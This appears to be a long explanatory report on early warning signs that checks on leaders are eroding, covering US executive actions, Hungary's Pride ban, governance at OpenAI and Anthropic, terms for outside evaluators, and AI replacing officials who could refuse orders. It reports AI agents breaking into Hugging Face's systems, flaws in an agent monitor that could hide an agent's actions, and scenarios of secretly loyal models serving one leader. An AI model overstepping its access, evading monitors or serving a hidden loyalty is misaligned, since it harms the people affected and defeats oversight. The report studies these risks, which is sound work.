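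Part of the rise in these totals also comes from better searching. Lawfare, which publishes Pompilio's tracker, expected its count to grow as staff checked more court districts, and it has urged the federal courts to collect the data themselves. Because the courts have not, no comparable count exists for earlier presidents, and nobody can say exactly how far the present rate exceeds the earlier rate. Legal scholars who have followed the cases nevertheless regard the present rate as unprecedented.

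### Facial recognition at banned gatherings in Hungary

In February 2025 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán told the organizers of Budapest Pride, an annual LGBT march, not to bother preparing for that year's event. On March 17 members of the governing parties introduced a bill banning gatherings that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors, and parliament passed it the next day by 136 votes to 27. Attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about $540, and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

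The Hungarian law made attending a banned march a petty offense and let police use facial recognition for all petty offenses. The system compares a picture of an unknown person with the photographs in official databases. Courts could still review a ban on a march, and the data protection authority kept its powers. But police could search for a face without a judge's approval, so a participant might learn of the search only when the fine arrived.

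The government said it was protecting children. In April parliament amended the constitution to put children's right to protection above nearly every other right, including the right to assemble. Critics, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, said the aim was to frighten people away from a peaceful march, and that the technology would work just as well on any other protest the government might ban.

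The European Union's AI Act was hard to apply here. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searches for missing people or terrorism suspects, but Hungary could argue that comparing recorded pictures after a march is not real-time. Penalties for breaking the prohibition also didn't start until August 2, five weeks after Pride.

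The city of Budapest held the march on June 28 as a municipal event, which its mayor argued did not need police permission. Organizers estimated that up to 200,000 people came, far more than in earlier years. In July the police said they would not fine participants, although prosecutors later charged the mayor. The threat of facial recognition evidently did not deter people that day, but the police still had the legal power to use it and could have done so against a smaller crowd with less publicity.

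### How much notice each step gave

Outsiders could see most of these steps coming, but rarely for long:

| Step | First clear public sign | Date of the step | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on testing AI models | Press reports by May 5, 2026 | June 2, 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Secrecy of the testing framework | Press reports on August 3 and 4, 2026 | By August 1, 2026 | None |
| US order on state AI laws | Leaked draft, November 19, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | About 3 weeks |
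| Action against Anthropic | Deadline set on February 24, 2026 | February 27, 2026 | 3 days |
| Hungarian law | Bill introduced on March 17, 2025 | March 18, 2025 | 1 day |

Careful observers could have had a little more warning than the table shows, but the earlier signs were less specific. Hegseth's January instruction on contracts came about seven weeks before the action against Anthropic, and Orbán's speech came more than three weeks before the Hungarian bill. Neither showed what the leader would do. The same was true of the testing order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed early reports that officials were still choosing between several kinds of review. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that Politico published a nearly identical draft of the order on May 22. The draft included the classified benchmark, but it appeared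 only 11 days before the signing. Trump also postponed the signing in May, so for a while the leak looked like a false alarm.

Several steps became official long before they had much effect. Officials had 60 days to write the testing framework. The FTC's statement on state laws was still a proposal five months after the vote. Hungary's law passed more than three months before Pride, which gave the organizers and the mayor time to plan around it. For someone who wants to resist a step like these, the time between its announcement and its effect may be more useful than the few days or weeks before the announcement.

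Officials can disregard a court order without advance warning, because nobody can tell until the order's deadline has passed. Judges can find out sooner by setting early deadlines and requiring officials to swear that they have complied. An administration's poor record of compliance in earlier cases is a good reason to do so from the start.

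## How company leaders weaken the bodies that check them

AI companies created most of the bodies that check their chief executives and can often rewrite those bodies' rules, so leaders can usually weaken them without breaking the law. A warning sign can be as small as a director not receiving a document, and the public may not learn of it until somebody sues years later.

### How the internal checks work

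In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust instead choose all or most of their companies' directors, so that people whose first duty is not to investors decide who supervises management. A safety committee of directors or senior staff reviews models before release. Outside evaluators work under contract.

Directors and evaluators mostly know what managers and employees tell them, so the early signs of failure usually involve information or the people who supply it:

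- Executives keep something from the directors, or tell different people different things.
- The chief executive tries to remove a director who has criticized the company.
- Departing employees must promise silence to keep money they have already earned.
- The company loosens its safety rules, or replaces the people in charge of them, without announcing it.
- Evaluators get less time or access, or have to cut or delay their findings.

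Former OpenAI directors, executives and staff, along with outside evaluators, have described all of these signs at the company since 2022. OpenAI disputes what several of the signs mean.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023 the six-member board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a board member.

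Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, said on a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of the release from Twitter. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. She said that because she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account differed, she sent the model through the safety board as a precaution.

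In the weeks before the dismissal, the conflict reached the board. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavorably with Anthropic's. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Altman allegedly misled one director into believing that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that December that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate anyone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had meanwhile spent months collecting evidence against Altman, and sent the board a 52-page memo that described "a consistent pattern of lying."

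On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it harder for them to do their job. He returned within five days, after about 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had made plans to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later denied demanding the reinstatement. Sutskever, one of the four directors, changed sides and said he regretted the decision. He, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

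The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to make the decision last. It published almost no evidence for its decision, and many employees held shares that stood to lose much of their value. Even Murati, who had complained about Altman, testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors may have been right about Altman's candor and still handled the dismissal badly.

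Altman testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board." He was a witness in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, so lawyers with an interest in making Altman look bad chose much of what the jury saw. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

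### The inquiry and the exit agreements

The journalist Ronan Farrow says in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the directors who had dismissed Altman agreed to leave only if there was an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board. The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

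Companies have an ordinary reason to prefer an oral report, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand a written one. But without a written record, later directors and regulators can't check how the firm reached its conclusion. Farrow notes that the same firm's reports on the Enron and WorldCom scandals were hundreds of pages long.

By May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their concern about safety had recently left, according to Transformer. One of them, Jan Leike, helped lead the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power, but Leike said it was "struggling for compute". The company closed the team that month and said it was integrating the work across its research.

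Most of those who left said little in public. On May 17 the news site Vox reported a reason. OpenAI's exit agreement required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some employees were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity to be able to speak freely.

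Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause embarrassed him and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares and carried Altman's signature, though the signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to their promise. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements could also discourage staff from reporting problems to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to report them.

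Exit agreements like these can hide other signs. A run of resignations is normally a visible warning to outsiders, who can ask those who left for an explanation. When former employees have agreed to stay silent in exchange for money, outsiders may take that silence to mean that nothing was wrong. In 2023, an outsider could have asked whether any departing employee was free to criticize OpenAI, and a refusal to answer would have been informative.

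### The attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI argued that investors would not supply the money it needed on the existing terms.

This time an overseer outside the company stopped the change. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of both states, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025, with these main conditions:

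- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and stop a model's release. Its chair sits on the foundation's board and only observes the company's.
- The company must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

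The company cannot drop these conditions as easily as its own policies, because an attorney general can enforce them in court. Their weak point is that the foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. Bret Taylor, for example, chairs both boards. Directors who approved a plan on the company's board are unlikely to block it on the foundation's, which is why the committee chair's separate position matters.

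Two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, left the role without an announcement from the company. The first moved in July 2024. The second revealed on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had left the role weeks earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Shortly after Obsolete asked for comment, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. It no longer tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and it let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. The same month, METR complained that it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, and OpenAI denied compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

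### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's foundation still controls the company, at least formally. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) writes that the new directors are pressing harder for investor returns and that there is "little chance" of another dramatic dismissal.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. In February 2026 it disbanded the successor to its Superalignment team after 16 months, according to TNW, a technology news site. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that leaders for each type of risk now report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Specialists may well do better work close to the people who build the models, but they are also easier to overrule there, because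 their manager may be the person who wants the model released.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the main contact for METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that examined the incident from outside. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for earlier work and had been unable to get removed.

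OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denies that their safety concerns played any part. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence either way. The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would be little burden to an innocent company, and without them employees have to guess what might get them dismissed.

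Several of these signs came early enough to be useful as warnings. The alleged move against Toner came weeks before she lost her seat. The critical directors were replaced about four months before the inquiry that left no written report, and six months before Superalignment closed. The researchers were dismissed about six weeks before OpenAI published narrower terms for evaluators than Altman had promised. The order of events does not prove that one caused the next, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture began before the board's defeat. The main exception to this pattern is the plan to end the nonprofit's control, which looked like the most serious sign, but two state officials got it reversed within about five months.

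### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The filing for its public share sale in October 2026 gives special powers to two shares. One belongs to the trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders and carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the support of three other founders.

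The argument for shielding Anthropic's leaders from investors begins with the cost that safety measures can carry. The company warns in the filing that it may make decisions that lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in February was such a decision. OpenAI's experience also supports the argument, since employees with shares and a large investor helped defeat a board that had tried to check its chief executive. A trust would probably not last long in a similar dispute if investors could vote out its directors.

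But investors sometimes demand more safety. Shareholder activists at Meta tried for years to raise the issue of child safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement over such concerns. At Anthropic, a similar proposal would fail if the founders voted against it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic's filing says its voting structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

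Because the trust, an outside body, elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The exemption therefore gives an insider a say in who joins the board.

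The trust's share protects the directors who are best placed to overrule management, while the founders' share protects management and takes away a check that shareholders in most listed companies have. The trust replaces part of that check because it can change the majority of the board, but no independent body votes in the shareholders' place on proposals or on the other directors. Anthropic disclosed all of this before it sold the shares, but its public investors cannot undo the arrangement.

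Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, but it can elect directors who would, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* OpenAI's board could dismiss its CEO directly and did so in 2023, but he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders have stayed together for more than five years, so trustees who wanted to replace one of them would have to expect the others, and many employees, to threaten to leave. However, the trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they would not lose money if the company's value fell.

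Trustees can more easily act on smaller matters. Three things to watch are who picks new trustees, who can change the trust's powers, and whether the directors elected by the trust ever vote against management. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would elect their own successors. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and if the founders' share counts in such a vote, they start with just over half.

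In February 2026 Anthropic also loosened its safety rules, dropping a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its leaders argued that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors carried on. The company announced the change openly and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. That is better than doing it secretly, but the change still left outsiders without a clear rule to hold the company to.

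### What evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can tell directors and the public things that management would rather not disclose, but only if the company gives them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

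On September 12, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Anthropic published its terms for METR on October 15. OpenAI published agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
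|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly resist control |
| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavorable |
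| Saying so in public | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can veto a report. The larger difference is who chooses the subject. METR can investigate an incident at Anthropic because it seems important. At OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR asked to analyze internal incidents, but its first assessment instead covers misbehavior in a single large training run. None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They also don't cover secret loyalties, the danger that a model covertly serves a company's leader, because Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers.

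The rules also restrict Apollo's dealings with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Few employees are likely to try after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators also cannot read the company's internal messages.

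OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for evaluations of this kind, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. The new terms are more open than those of an earlier exercise, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11 to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary on October 22. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

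Anthropic's terms also vary by evaluator. Only METR has the widest access. Organizations on the lowest of three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic's arrangement began voluntarily. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

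A good test of a company's arrangement with evaluators is how it treats them after a critical report. In March 2026 METR published several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring, as METR's *Updates* records, and in October it received wider access. At OpenAI, METR's critical report on Hugging Face came out in late August. By mid-November the company had dismissed METR's main contact and agreed to a narrower assessment than METR wanted. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI did invite METR back. But anyone can track what follows critical reports, because the dates of reports and agreements are public.

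### Regulators and critics outside the company

Company leaders can also try to influence the public bodies that regulate them. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The committee wants one national standard instead of many state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored his state's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

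This spending is legal, and it doesn't by itself erode oversight, because a regulator keeps its powers whoever wins an election. It is also a poor warning sign, since nearly every large industry does it. Spending against a legislator for writing an oversight law is more informative because, like the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, it shows others in the same position what to expect. Anthropic's donation raises a milder version of the same worry, because a company that helps elect its future regulators may expect them to listen to it, even if it is asking for stricter rules.

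Legal demands on critics are rarer. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees about the bill.

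Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Encode said Musk was not funding it. A company may reasonably ask whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI demanded messages to legislators about a state law that had little to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that the demand "doesn't seem great." Even if a court later narrows such a demand, a group with a handful of employees has to pay a lawyer to respond.

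### How well red flags predict misconduct in companies

AI companies are too few and too new to show how often such signs lead to something worse, but researchers have studied similar signs in other companies for decades. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting 1998–2007* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 cases in which US regulators alleged accounting fraud and compared the companies with similar ones that faced no such allegation. Of the accused companies, 26 percent had changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last allegedly fraudulent ones, compared with 12 percent of the others over the same period.

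Changes of auditor were about twice as common at companies where there was fraud. Their value as a warning sign depends on how common fraud is. Suppose one company in ten is committing fraud, the rate that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate for large US companies in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). Among 1,000 companies, 26 of the 100 fraudulent ones would change auditors, and so would 108 of the 900 honest ones, so about 19 percent of the companies that changed auditors would be fraudulent. If only one company in a hundred were committing fraud, that share would be about 2 percent. Both figures are rough, because regulators miss many frauds and the ones they miss may look different.

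Directors' departures can also be a warning sign. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that after an independent director left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their past accounts and to be sued for securities fraud. One explanation is that directors see trouble coming and leave to protect their reputations. The directors who left OpenAI in 2023, however, had lost a fight over the chief executive, so their departures were better evidence of who had power in the company than of the state of its accounts.

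The 2010 fraud study also found that the boards of fraudulent and honest companies differed little in size, composition or how often they met. Fraud is a different problem from an unsafe AI model, but the finding is a reason not to judge a company's oversight by its governance chart. A recorded vote against management by Anthropic's trust-elected directors, or a release stopped by OpenAI's safety committee, would be better evidence that those bodies work than the powers in their charters.

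## AI systems in place of officials who could refuse

Many of the signs described so far became public because an insider talked. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the White House's request to CAISSI, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity to speak freely about OpenAI. Other insiders refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Overseers depend on these insiders, who may be soldiers, clerks or engineers and are not overseers in the sense used here because they have no duty to check the leader. An inspector learns little if nobody reports anything, and a legislature can't vote if soldiers keep its members out.

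In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let leaders do without officials who could refuse orders. They write about the seizure of a whole country, but much of their argument also applies to smaller steps.

### The argument

It has five steps:

1. A leader cannot run a government, an army or a company alone. Even dictators rely on other people to carry out their orders.
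2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or report an order they think is illegal, and a leader has to allow for that.
3. AI systems will become able to do these people's jobs, and competition between armies and between companies will push leaders to use them.
4. Developers could build systems that obey one person, or a small group could keep the best systems for itself.
5. A leader could then give an illegal order without needing anybody who might refuse it, even though every law about courts, legislatures and inspectors was still in force.

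History supports steps 1 and 2 well, while step 3 is a forecast. Step 4 covers what the authors call three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** The systems openly obey the leader. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so it can sound reasonable to demand that military AI follow that person's orders. In one of the authors' scenarios, a government in a hurry buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first.
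- **Secret loyalty.** A system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. The authors think a chief executive is the likeliest culprit. That person could order obedient AI staff to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until an army bought the result.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people reserve the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They may not need to replace anyone, because they could outmatch everyone else.

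According to the paper, government AI systems probably won't be loyal only to a leader by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the military. The paper warns that leaders may push the other way for ordinary reasons, such as wanting their policies carried out, and that a war or another emergency may cut scrutiny short.

### Seoul, December 3, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to demand its end. Lawmakers did so at 1:02 a.m. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several people who slowed the operation down:

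- Colonel Kim Moon-sang had to approve flights through Seoul's airspace. He turned down the troops' helicopters three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because they would not say clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by 40 minutes.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building. He told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of a military legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers, because a search requires a specific criminal allegation.
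- Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, did not carry out an order to help arrest politicians.

Yoon denied ordering any arrests, but a court ruling supports Hong's account. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for Hong's former superior, who had falsely claimed that Yoon gave no such orders (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief*, 2026).

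Some of the better-known refusals are less clear-cut. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly. But he had already sent his soldiers there. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The national police chief did not help find the politicians on an arrest list, but he sent police to the Assembly and received a 12-year sentence.

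Others obeyed, including a special forces unit that broke the building's windows and cut its power. Its commander received a 12-year prison sentence (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026).

The refusals were only part of what saved the vote. Lawmakers and citizens also barricaded the entrances, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes. But the September verdict supports the idea that the reluctance mattered. The judges found that one commander's troops did not use direct force because field officers and soldiers acted passively and citizens resisted, according to a Korean news report, 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, and both he and the prosecution have appealed. He argued that the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts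 had paralyzed the government and left him no other option.

If software had made the airspace decision, the outcome would have depended on who had written its rule and who could change it that night. A program that cleared every flight with valid military credentials would have let the helicopters through at 10:46. One that required a stated purpose would have stopped them, as Kim did, unless someone senior could override it. Kim's superiors could have replaced him too, but they would have needed to find a willing officer within minutes.

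### What outsiders could look for

Five possible warning signs are contracts or specifications that put a leader's instructions above the law, the removal of logs, a single supplier for critical systems, access limited to a few officials, and the automation of bodies that check the executive.

No published government contract puts a leader's instructions above the law, and the closest documented cases are about who decides what the law allows. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the US government, circulated a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and under it systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own policies, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead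 of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. By June the agency had replaced it with a version that pulled back from the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The word "lawful" does set a limit, and a government has good reason not to let a software company decide which legal tasks the government may perform. But when the system is used, the person giving the order judges whether it is lawful. Yoon maintained that his declaration of martial law was a legitimate emergency measure, and the Constitutional Court did not rule otherwise until four months later. An officer told that an order is lawful can still doubt it and refuse, but a system built never to refuse what its user calls lawful would carry it out.

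The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has also moved in this direction. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon could keep its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought Anthropic's intentions might well be noble but considered them irrelevant. The ruling leaves in place the August decision from San Francisco against the parallel designation. In that decision, the court criticized the Pentagon's risk assessment for a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*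 reports.

In 2025, Forethought proposed contract terms as one remedy, and hoped they would be hard for a leader to remove because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone. The Pentagon got around such terms by dropping the supplier, and a court has now accepted that a built-in refusal can count as a security risk.

There are gaps in how agencies keep AI logs, but there is no documented case of officials deleting logs to avoid scrutiny. A 2026 National Archives memo tells agencies to keep AI prompts and results that they rely on for decisions or official business. They need not keep unused results or other material generated for "personal convenience", according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. This distinction is sensible, but each agency decides for itself which conversations to keep. The National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records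 Subject to FOIA?* notes that no federal appeals court had yet ruled on whether the public can request officials' chatbot histories. A warning sign would be an agency turning off logging in a system it already uses, or moving sensitive work to one that keeps no logs.

The US government has several AI suppliers, and civilian agencies had discount deals in 2026 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But the Pentagon is removing Claude, which leaves it with one fewer independent developer whose systems could check the others'. Forethought recommends that militaries use several AI suppliers so that one company's secretly loyal model could control only some of the systems.

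The only example of limited access is a weak one. An executive order lets parts of the government use the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, but this head start is short, and the developer's own staff have the same model throughout. The head start would matter more if AI progress sped up enough for a month's lead to be decisive, or if the government extended the period without saying so.

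Forethought gives an electoral commission as an example of an oversight body that could be automated. No US election authority, court or inspector general is known to have handed its decisions to an AI system. The closest case is ordinary agencies, where AI is taking over some of the work of staff whose objections used to slow things down.

### AI in US rulemaking

When a US agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its reasons, and a court can strike down the rule if those reasons are poor. The career lawyers and specialists who write the reasons are often the ones who notice that the evidence is lacking.

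In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes, and he said Trump was "very excited about this initiative." The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

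The stated aim is speed, which is reasonable because a rule can take years and some of the text is routine. Staff objected that mistakes could injure people, and one expected to end up proofreading "this machine product". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. Two senior technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim "a marketing thing."

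The case is mild because people still sign the rules and courts still review them, and there is no evidence that the department wanted AI in order to get around staff who refused. The harder problem is finding out when AI helped to write a rule. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues, in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that people who want to challenge a rule on those grounds lack the information to sue, because agencies don't disclose AI's role and it may not be evident from the text. In October the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, began studying the algorithmic tools that agencies use on public comments, according to The Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026).

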